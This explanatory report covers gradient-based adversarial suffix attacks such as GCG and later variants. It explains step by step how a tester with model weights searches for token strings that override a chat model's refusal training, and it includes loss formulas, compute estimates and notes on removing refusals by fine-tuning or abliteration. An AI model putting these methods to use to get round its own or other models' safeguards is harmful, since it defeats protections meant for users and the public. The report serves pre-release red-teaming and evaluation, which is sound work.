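# Gradient-based adversarial suffix search in the testing of language models before release

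## What is an adversarial suffix, and who can search for one before a release?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text added to the end of a request to change how a language model responds. It can make a chat model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The string often looks like gibberish because a program assembles it piece by piece, using calculations from inside the model to decide which piece to change next. The best-known such program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. People had already got past chatbots' refusals by writing invented scenarios by hand, but this was laborious, and earlier attempts to automate it had limited success.

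The search needs access to the model's weights. The developer has that access before anyone else, so it can test before release whether a suffix gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them once they are released.

### Tokens, weights and refusals

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and a little to words like "a" or "located". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

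$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ is the probability of token number n+1 given the n tokens before it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36.

The model computes these probabilities from the text through a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights. There are billions of them, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and training sets their values. In practice, a finished model is a very large file of weights and a small program that runs it.

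Models learn from text that contains plenty of objectionable material, so developers train them further to decline requests for it. This fine-tuning changes the weights so that, after a forbidden request, the opening words of a refusal are very probable and the opening words of an answer are very improbable. Inside the model, a refusal consists only of this shift in probabilities. An adversarial suffix exploits the fact that these probabilities depend on every token in the input, including tokens that have nothing to do with the request.

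### What the suffix does, and why the gradient helps

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about chess. A user's message does not reach the model on its own. The chat software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of it and a marker that opens the model's answer behind it, and the user controls only the part in between. An attacker leaves the question as it is and adds a row of empty slots:

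*Name a common chess opening.* [slot 1] [slot 2] [slot 3] … [slot 20]

The search tries tokens in the slots until the reply is likely to begin as a helpful answer would, and it targets only those first few words. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts a reply this way tends to complete it. Because the search leaves the request unchanged, the suffix need not depend on the request's wording and may work after many other requests. A suffix that works this way is called universal.

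Filling the slots at random is hopeless. Zou and colleagues used 20 slots, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 ways to fill them. The gradient makes the problem manageable. The model turns each token into a row of numbers and then does only smooth arithmetic on them, so a tiny change in one number produces a tiny change in any score computed from the output. Suppose the score is the probability that the reply opens as the attacker wants. If raising one input number by 0.001 lifts that probability from 0.0100 to 0.0102, the rate of change at that point is 0.2. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input number, and a computer can calculate them all in a single backward pass through the model.

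Developers use the same calculation in training to work out how a score responds to changes in the model's weights, which they then adjust. In a suffix search, the tester keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the score responds to changes in the input. This gives an estimate, for every slot and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the score would improve if that token were in that slot. In the example above, the calculation produces 640,000 estimates at once.

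The gradient only estimates the effect of a swap. It gives the rate of change at the current token, but a token can only be replaced whole, and the rate may be different by the time the replacement is reached. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them to see which one actually helps.

### Who can compute a gradient before release

The backward pass runs through the weights, so a person who can only send messages to a model cannot perform it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities of the output tokens, and may allow some fine-tuning. White-box access includes the gradients. In the chess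 example, a grey-box tester could measure how close a given suffix comes to working but would have to find improvements by trial and error, while a white-box tester gets the 640,000 estimates.

A developer has white-box access to its own model, and so does any internal red team (staff whose job is to attack the model) that is given the weights. Outsiders usually have much less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) noted that voluntary external audits had mostly examined only inputs and outputs (black-box access), although many evaluation techniques need weights, activations, gradients or the ability to fine-tune. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still often limited to black-box access and were also short of time. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice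 for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match white-box access to the most demanding of the code's three standards, which is for "more innovative" processes.

Developers of closed models have a reason to withhold gradients and activations from evaluators, because this access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model or even recover parts of its weights. The risk matters much less if the developer plans to publish the weights a few weeks later. It still matters somewhat, because the developer might decide not to publish after seeing the test results, and would then want the weights kept secret. To reduce this risk, evaluators can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that returns gradients while the weights stay on the developer's servers.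 Either arrangement is enough for a suffix search.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that audits of open-weight systems require full access to weights and internal states because the people who download the model will have the same access. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework's example of a cautious release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated in controlled settings before the company widened access and finally published the weights.

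Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it gave four outside organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. But early access can mean anything from a chat window to the full weights, and an outside group can run a gradient search only if it has the full weights or access close to that.

### Why an open-weight release raises the stakes

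In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time, and outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. It could stop distributing the model, which would make it harder to find, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

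A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues observe that the correction helps only where downstream developers install it. If a suffix is discovered a month after release, a company running a closed service can block the string at once and later replace the model for every user. With an open-weight model, the suffix keeps working on each copy whose owner hasn't updated, and quite possibly on products that other firms have built from the original. Tse and colleagues list adversarial vulnerabilities among the flaws that spread this way when a large share of applications is built on a few base models.

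Before release, the developer decides who can compute gradients on the model to search for a suffix, but afterwards anyone can do so for as long as they like.

The filters that companies put around hosted models are little help here. They are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and, as Casper and colleagues note, anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, and that a business running such a model on its own machines may have to add its own safeguards. Some businesses will do this well, but others won't do it at all, and then the refusals trained into the weights are the only barrier left.

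The Chinese developer DeepSeek's release policy now requires it to assess its downloadable models separately from its website and programming interface, and to test those models without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) states that the irreversibility of release makes "every pre-release action all the more important". A developer that holds a model back can still publish it next year, when defences may have improved, but it can't recall a model it has already published.

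### Two attackers

How useful a suffix is depends on who uses it. For example, a shop might download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers as a customer assistant. A customer who wants to misuse the assistant can type whatever he likes, but he cannot change the weights, the shop's instructions or any filters the shop has installed. He is a prompt-only attacker, meaning someone who controls only some of the text the model reads. Someone who writes a web page that the assistant consults is in much the same position.

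A weight holder has a copy of the model, and so can rewrite its standing instructions, leave out the filters, compute gradients and change the weights. In an interview with CBS News, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Before release, the weight holders are the developer and any testers it trusts with a copy. After an open-weight release, anyone with a large enough computer can be a weight holder.

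Skill varies widely within that group. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users, who do not modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They also stress that actors in one tier can use what those in another produce. For example, once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

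The two attackers differ in their access to the model, and one person can be both. The shop's troublesome customer can download the same open-weight model at home, use its weights to search for a suffix, and then paste that suffix into the shop's chat window. Whether the suffix still works there depends on how much the shop has changed its copy of the model and what filters it runs.

Someone who has a model's weights and only wants harmful answers on their own computer seems to have little reason to search for a suffix. They can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights, which hobbyists call abliteration. They may also be able to download a version that someone else has already altered. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security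 firm Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The people best equipped to search for a suffix therefore seem to need one least, which raises the question of why a developer should spend scarce time checking for one before a release.

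## How does the search work, step by step?

To measure how close a suffix is to working, the tester chooses the first few words of the desired reply in advance (the target string) and computes the probability that the model will begin its reply with them. GCG then changes the suffix one token at a time to raise that probability.

### The loss

In the chess example, the tester might choose the target "A common opening". Count each word as one token, and suppose the slots hold a meaningless string. The model refuses chess questions, so "A" has a probability of only 0.04 as the first word of the reply. Once "A" is in place, "common" has a probability of 0.8, and after that "opening" has 0.625. The product is 0.02. GCG works with the negative logarithm of this product, known as the token-forcing loss:

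$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss here is 3.91. A loss of zero would mean the reply is certain to begin with the target. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds its own amount to the loss: 3.22 for "A", 0.22 for "common" and 0.47 for "opening". Most of the loss comes from the first word, where a refusal and an answer start to differ.

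If the loss is below 0.69, software that always picks the most probable token will output the target, because the whole string has a probability above one half and so each of its tokens must too. A somewhat higher loss can also be enough, because each token only has to be more probable than any alternative.

To compute the loss, the tester places the target after the prompt and runs the model once, without generating any text, which gives the probabilities of all the target's tokens together. This takes much less computation than scoring a complete reply. As Carlini, Nasr and colleagues point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), that would require generating the reply token by token and then sending the gradient back through every one of those runs.

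### Why an opening is enough

Carlini and colleagues tried to make models produce toxic language, and found that once a model began its reply with some, it continued without further prompting. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own opening words, and in ordinary text the start of an answer is usually followed by the rest of it.

Zou and colleagues used a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it. In earlier attacks that used images, forcing only the first token had often been enough. In text, however, a suffix that amounted to "forget that, tell me a joke" would make a cheerful first word very likely and leave the chess question unanswered. They decided against targeting a complete answer because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the tester writes down may be improbable. Targeting a complete answer would also tie the suffix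 to a single request.

Even if the target opening is well chosen, a model that produces it may not go on to comply. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, describe models that produce the target words and then refuse in the next sentence or write something harmless. The loss only measures how close the model is to producing the opening, so someone still has to check the rest of the reply.

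### Why the search is hard

The number of possible suffixes, 10^90, does not alone make the search hard, because machine learning usually handles searches this large with gradient descent. This method moves every input number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. It works well on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Carlini and colleagues used it to alter images shown to four models that accept both images and text, and got the toxic output they wanted in every case within 500 steps.

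Text can't be changed in small steps, because no token lies a thousandth of the way from "lamp" to "river". A tester who has the model's weights can feed it arbitrary numbers in place of tokens. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to construct, but the resulting numbers typically match no real tokens, so nobody could type them into a chat window. The vocabulary therefore seems to be the main obstacle, much more than the refusal training.

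GCG searches among real tokens by changing one token at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient to narrow the possible changes to 512, runs the model on each, keeps the best one and repeats. Testing every possible change would take 640,000 runs per step, which is not feasible.

### One iteration of GCG

The search can start from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of identical punctuation marks. With the default settings of Zou and colleagues, each iteration goes as follows:

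1. Run the model forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient, which gives an estimate for every token in every slot.
2. In each of the 20 slots, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, by picking a slot and then one of the tokens on its shortlist.
4. Apply each swap on its own to the current suffix, run the model on the result, and compute the exact loss.
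5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and throw the rest away.

The search repeats this 500 times, so it computes an exact loss for 256,000 altered suffixes in total. That is fewer than half of the 640,000 the exhaustive method would need for its first change.

The first step uses a mathematical trick, since a derivative requires something that can change by a small amount. The row of numbers that stands for a token $v$ inside the model is its embedding, $e_v$. The token in a given slot can be written as 32,000 indicators, with a one for the token that is there and a zero for every other token (a one-hot vector). The model's input at that slot is the sum of all the embeddings, each multiplied by its indicator. With a single one and the rest zeros, the sum is simply the embedding of the current token. But the formula also accepts fractions, even though no real text contains a tenth of a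 token, and so the loss has a derivative with respect to each indicator. As Xu and colleagues show, that derivative is

$$g_v = \nabla_{e} L \cdot e_v$$

where $\nabla_{e} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers now in the slot. The estimated change in loss from replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ is then $g_v - g_u$. Within one slot $u$ is the same for every candidate, so GCG can rank the candidates by $g_v$ alone and shortlist the most negative.

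The sampling differs a little between versions of the program. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version in HarmBench, a public benchmark for such attacks. That version goes through the slots in turn instead of picking them at random, so each slot gets 25 or 26 of the 512 trials.

That version also filters out suffixes whose tokens would change if they were typed as text. The search works on tokens, but a user enters characters, which the software then splits into tokens. If the search has put the tokens "chess" and "board" next to each other, the software may turn them into the single token "chessboard", and the model would receive a different suffix from the one the search scored. The filter drops any candidate that changes in this way, unless all of them do. An attacker who has the model's weights can feed in the tokens directly and does not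 need the filter, but a suffix that fails it may be useless to an attacker who can only enter prompts.

In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's. This sometimes lets the search leave a dead end, but it also means the last suffix may not be the best. For their attacks on several models, Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

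### A worked example

Suppose the suffix has only three slots and may use only five words: *lamp*, *river*, *seven*, *under* and *fish*. This gives 125 possible suffixes. The search starts from *lamp lamp lamp*, where the target "A common opening" has a probability of 0.02 and the loss is 3.91. Each slot could take any of four other words, so there are 12 possible swaps.

The tester runs the backward pass, shortlists the two best words for each slot, and draws four of the resulting six swaps for an exact check. The numbers below are invented.

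| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2: *lamp* to *river* | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.012 |
| Slot 3: *lamp* to *under* | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.037 |
| Slot 1: *lamp* to *seven* | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.067 |
| Slot 2: *lamp* to *under* | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.022 |

By the gradient's estimate, *river* in slot 2 is clearly the best swap, so a search that relied on the gradient alone would choose it. The exact check shows that this swap would raise the loss from 3.91 to 4.4. GCG instead chooses *seven* in slot 1, which lowers the loss to 2.7. The target's probability more than triples, to about 0.067, but the model would still almost certainly refuse.

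The next iteration starts from *seven lamp lamp* and computes a new gradient. The old estimates no longer apply, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. *River* in slot 2 might now be an excellent choice. The two shortlisted swaps that were not drawn might also have been better than *seven*, but the search did not test them.

### How good is the gradient's advice?

Mistakes like the one with *river* are common in real searches. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their ranking by actual loss over 640 samples. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

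Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The estimate multiplies how well a swap's direction matches the right one by how far the swap moves the embedding, so a token with a very distant embedding can score high even if its direction is poor. The rate of change measured at the current token is also least reliable for distant tokens. The results in *Faster-GCG* fit this account. Adding a distance penalty to the ranking raised agreement with the actual losses to 0.285, which is still weak.

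*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates particular features inside a model, looked at the swaps that had lowered the loss and checked how the gradient had ranked them. The highest-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the improvements, so the shortlist is better than a random one. But improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, so the shortlist misses many useful swaps. *ADAPT* also found that the gradient ranks certain common tokens too highly.

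GCG can tolerate such poor guidance from the gradient because it uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then checks each one against the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The prediction does not have to be exact because the same check still applies.

### One suffix for many requests

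So far the search has worked on a single request. To find a universal suffix, the tester collects several requests and writes a target for each that restates the request. GCG then searches for one suffix that lowers the sum of the losses. Suppose one swap lowers the loss on the chess question by 1.5 but raises it by 1.0 on a question about draughts, while another swap lowers both by 0.4. The second swap is better because it lowers the total loss by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the first.

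The search also adds up the requests' gradients to make the shortlist. Zou and colleagues first clip each gradient to a standard length, because otherwise a request whose loss was very sensitive to the suffix could dominate the shortlist.

The search begins with the first request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on every request included so far. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by optimising for the full set from the start. They used 25 requests, so by the end of a successful search, each iteration involves computing 25 exact losses for each of the 512 candidates, or 12,800 in total.

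The search can include several models in much the same way. If two models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), their gradients have one entry for each token of the same vocabulary, so the search can add them together. Zou and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. An attack that works on embeddings cannot combine models so easily, because the same embedding values mean different things in different models.

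The suffixes are sometimes partly readable. Some that Zou and colleagues found contained fragments that read like instructions to begin the reply roughly as the target did, although the search started from an arbitrary string and had no rule favouring readable text. They had the impression that this happened more often when they optimised over several requests and models.

### Where the method came from

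Most of GCG's parts come from earlier work. The gradient estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling programs that sort text into categories. In one example, changing the last letter of the word "mood" made a program switch its label for an article about the centenary of Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. *HotFlip* finds such changes by estimating the effect of every possible letter swap from one forward and one backward pass, whereas a direct search would have to run the program once for each swap.

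*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) averaged this gradient over a batch of inputs to find a short snippet that would work on all of them, which is the basic idea of a universal suffix. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues adapted the search to study what language models know, not to attack them. They looked for extra tokens that would help a model fill in a blank correctly. Their program works on one slot at a time, shortlists tokens for it by gradient, and then runs the model on every token on the list, whereas GCG shortlists tokens for all the slots and runs the model on only a random sample of them. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced a related method called ARCA. Like AutoPrompt, it works on one slot at a time, but it averages gradients taken at several possible tokens to get a better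 estimate.

Two other methods turn the text into something continuous, apply ordinary gradient descent, and convert the result back into tokens:

- GBDA, from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gives each slot a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. At the end it draws actual tokens from them. A draw can fail even after a successful optimisation, so the program keeps drawing until one works or it reaches a limit.
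- PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a freely adjustable list of numbers for each slot. At every step it rounds the list to the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded list. Wen and colleagues used it mainly to find prompts for image generators.

These methods worked well on the tasks they were designed for. GBDA, for instance, cut the accuracy of several text classifiers from above 75% to below 10% in almost every case. It was much harder to get a chat model to say something it had been trained not to say.

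In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues reported that existing methods worked poorly. The researchers used ARCA and GBDA to insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation, aiming to produce one to three tokens of toxic text. When the inserted tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but in only 8% on Vicuna. GBDA's rates were 16% and 1%. Part of the difficulty was the marker that opens the model's answer, which always separates the attacker's text from the reply. In earlier tests of ARCA, the attacker had controlled the text right up to the output.

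The 8% should not be taken as good news about Vicuna's training. Carlini and colleagues showed why by testing the attacks on problems known to have a solution. They took text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". They then tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each text and noted the rarest continuation that any of them produced. Each attack had to find a sequence that produced this continuation, and the brute-force search had already found one.

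ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. Because these attacks miss most of the solutions known to exist, their failure cannot show that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would get past the training of text models as well.

### What GCG changed

Two of the people behind that conjecture, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GCG paper. The paper compares GCG with its predecessors on an objective test, in which the model must output one exact string chosen in advance. The user's entire message is the 20 adversarial tokens, with no request before them. The target strings average 16 tokens, and a single wrong token counts as a failure.

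Each method got 20 tokens and 500 steps. GCG and AutoPrompt both used a shortlist of 256 and 512 trials per step, while GBDA and PEZ each ran 16 attempts side by side and kept the best. Over 100 strings, the success rates were:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |

The failure of GBDA and PEZ fits what Wen and colleagues had written, that rounding a well-optimised continuous prompt to the nearest tokens badly damages it. PEZ rounds at every step to avoid this, but that was evidently not enough here, where the task required an exact string and even small errors meant failure.

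The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt is more surprising, because the two are nearly the same algorithm. At each step, AutoPrompt first picks one slot and runs all of that step's trials there, while GCG spreads them over all 20 slots. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" and show that it has a large effect, but they do not test why.

The likely reason is that most slots have no helpful swaps at any given step. In the worked example, a search limited to slot 2 would have compared *river* with *under* and reached a loss of 3.8, when a swap in slot 1 would have reached 2.7. The problem gets worse as the search goes on and the easy improvements run out. Suppose that only two of the 20 slots still have helpful swaps, and that each has ten of them on its shortlist of 256. AutoPrompt picks one of those two slots in one step out of ten, and the other nine steps are wasted. GCG's 512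 random draws include at least one of the helpful swaps about 87% of the time.

GCG's advantage depends on how demanding the task is. When Zou and colleagues needed only a compliant answer from Vicuna, rather than an exact string, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG. They also thought ARCA would probably improve if it searched all the slots at once, but they did not build that version.

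## How much compute does a search take, and what have newer methods gained?

A default GCG search against a model with 7 billion weights takes roughly an hour on one data-centre GPU. Nearly all of that time goes to running the model on candidate suffixes, so most newer methods try to check fewer candidates or find better ones.

### The cost of a default run

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. To process a token, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. A backward pass takes about 4. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) uses this rule to give competing attacks equal compute budgets. The rule is approximate and underestimates the compute for very long prompts.

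Suppose the developer's instructions, the request, the suffix and the target come to 100 tokens together. One forward pass through a model with 7 billion weights then costs

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 100 = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}$$

The 256,000 passes of a default run take about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. (This estimate and any below without a source were calculated for this report.) By the same rule, training the model on two trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, over 200,000 times as much.

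Computing the gradient accounts for only 0.6% of a run's compute. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, which together take as much compute as three forward passes, while evaluating the candidates takes 512 forward passes. Since speeding up the gradient calculation would save almost nothing, the larger savings come from testing fewer candidates, and halving their number roughly halves the compute.

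With 2,000 tokens of standing instructions in front of the request, the same search would take 21 times as much compute. But the tokens before the suffix never change, so the program can process them once and store the results. After that, it only has to process the suffix and whatever follows it.

### Larger models and more requests

The compute needed for a search grows in proportion to the number of weights in the model, so a model with 70 billion weights needs ten times as much as one with 7 billion. Finding a universal suffix for 25 requests takes up to 25 times as much compute as finding a suffix for one. It takes less if the search adds the requests gradually, as Zou and colleagues did.

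Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Such a model divides most of its weights into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the compute a search needs depends on the number of active weights. A search on a model with 100 billion weights, 5 billion of them active, needs less compute than one on an ordinary 7-billion-weight model. The tester still has to keep all 100 billion weights in memory, because different tokens use different experts. At two bytes per weight, that takes 200 gigabytes, or at least three GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

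We convert FLOP into time by assuming that the program runs on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, and achieves 40% of its maximum of 312 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

| Search (500 iterations, 512 candidates, 100 tokens) | FLOP | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One request, 7 billion weights | 3.6 × 10^17 | 0.8 |
| One request, 70 billion weights | 3.6 × 10^18 | 8 |
| One request, 100 billion weights with 5 billion active | 2.6 × 10^17 | 0.6 |
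| 25 requests, 7 billion weights | 9.0 × 10^18 | 20 |
| 25 requests, 70 billion weights | 9.0 × 10^19 | 200 |

The mixture-of-experts estimate is probably the most optimistic, since spreading work across experts and GPUs tends to waste time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the compute in the last row would cost about $400.

Reported times are of the same order as the estimate above. Xu and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per iteration for I-GCG, a successor to GCG, on an A800, a close relative of the A100. At that rate, 500 iterations take 48 minutes. But their setup checks only 256 candidates per iteration, for which the arithmetic above gives 24 minutes. Either their prompts were longer than 100 tokens or the program ran at closer to 20% of the chip's peak speed than 40%. The search used up to 33 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the size of a 7-billion-parameter model's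 weights.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for one suffix that would work on 20 requests, with 128 candidates per iteration. Ordinary GCG took 471 minutes, or nearly eight hours, on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. That is consistent with the calculated time of about four hours on the more powerful A100.

These figures are for a search that runs to the end, but a search for a single request can stop as soon as the suffix works, which happens early on some models. Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack needed an average of 21 iterations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, but 305 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Hard cases take much more compute. In the Purple Problem study, which tested models trained never to write the word "purple", each suffix took about 12 GPU-hours.

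The compute needed for a search does not protect a small open-weight model. Someone with a gaming graphics card can run the search overnight, and can often remove the model's refusals with less compute by fine-tuning it.

### Changing the loss

GCG's loss depends only on the opening of the reply. Several newer methods keep the same search but change the loss.

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, the model writes whole answers during the search. A classifier judges each answer, and the search changes the suffix to raise the probability of answers judged compliant. This makes the loss a much closer measure of whether the model will comply, but according to Panfilov and colleagues, choosing candidates this way takes about four times as many forward passes per step as using the ordinary loss.

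Xu and colleagues found a cheaper way to deal with models that produce the target and then refuse. They first collect a few of the model's refusals. The search then raises the probability of the target while lowering the probability that one of these refusals follows it:

$$L_1 = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}) + \alpha \log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{target})$$

They set α to 0.2, so the target still has most of the weight. In the chess example, a suffix that made the model write "A common opening" followed by an apology would now get a worse score than one that led to the name of an opening. Once the model produces the target, the program switches to a second loss, which lowers the probability of the unsatisfactory text the model has just written after it and so pushes the search towards a different continuation.

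On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the refusal term raised the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a reply counted as compliance, from 65% to 100%. It also cut the average number of iterations from 620 to 261. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the refusal term, because the version without it also used a different style of target, in which the model admits that its answer is harmful. Xu and colleagues think this style hinders the attack. Adding the second loss as well lowered the average to 243 iterations.

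Other losses ignore the reply altogether. Inside the model, each token's row of numbers changes as it passes from layer to layer, and these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Earlier research had found that a chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests mostly along one direction, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, search for a suffix that keeps the activations away from that direction. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and token, and $d$ is the refusal direction, the most effective of their losses is the average of

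$$\left(\frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}\right)^2$$

over all layers and all tokens. The tester doesn't have to choose a target string at all.

After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this loss reached a success rate of 91%, compared with 76% for GCG. But these rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a very loose standard that the model's replies to 39% of the harmful requests met even without a suffix. HarmBench's classifier counted 1% of the replies as successes for the new loss and none for GCG. When Cakar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations directly, the classifier counted 62% as successes. The suffixes had evidently stopped the model from using its usual refusal phrases without getting it to answer.

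### Choosing better swaps

To stop distant tokens from crowding the shortlist, Xu and colleagues rank tokens by direction alone at first. For the current token $u$ and a candidate $v$, they compute

$$\cos = \frac{-\nabla_e L \cdot (e_v - e_u)}{\lVert \nabla_e L \rVert \, \lVert e_v - e_u \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the swap points exactly along the direction of steepest improvement and 0 if it is at right angles to it. They keep the 256 tokens with the highest values for each slot. From these the program draws at random, giving higher probability to tokens with a larger estimated improvement. With everything else fixed, this change raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 55% to 65%, and the average number of iterations fell from 702 to 620.

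The choice after the exact check can also be short-sighted, because the candidate with the lowest loss may leave little room for further progress. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, scores each candidate by

$$E = L_{\text{now}} + \beta L_{\text{first}} - \gamma \Delta$$

where $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the beginning of the target alone, and $\Delta$ is an estimate of how much the next step could gain. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 2.7 and a likely further gain of 0.1, while another has a loss of 2.9 and a likely further gain of 0.8. GCG would take the first, but TACS might well prefer the second. A further correction keeps the program from relying too heavily on these estimates.

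On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TACS succeeded on 96.0% of requests after 500 steps, compared with 20.5% for GCG. TACS still reached 80.5% without its look-ahead term, so most of the gain over GCG comes from other parts of its design.

The result is also hard to compare with others. Xiao reports 30.8% for ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Xiao and colleagues, with the same lead author, report 43.7% using the same number of steps and candidates and the same classifier. A ten-point advantage over another paper's published figure is therefore very little evidence of a better method, because the baseline differs by about 13 points between these two similar setups.

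The plots in *TACS* show that GCG's loss keeps falling until the end of the run, but its success rate hardly improves after about step 350. A tester therefore can't assume from a falling loss that more steps will help.

Other methods make better use of what earlier calculations have found. MAC keeps a running average of the gradients,

$$m_t = \mu \, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu) \, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the current step. Programs that train models use the same device, called momentum, to smooth out erratic gradients. With MAC's default of μ = 0.4, the newest gradient makes up 60% of the average. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this lifted GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to only 56%.

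I-GCG swaps several tokens at once by combining the best candidates from a step. It still has to compute the exact loss of the combined suffix, because swaps that each lower the loss can raise it when made together.

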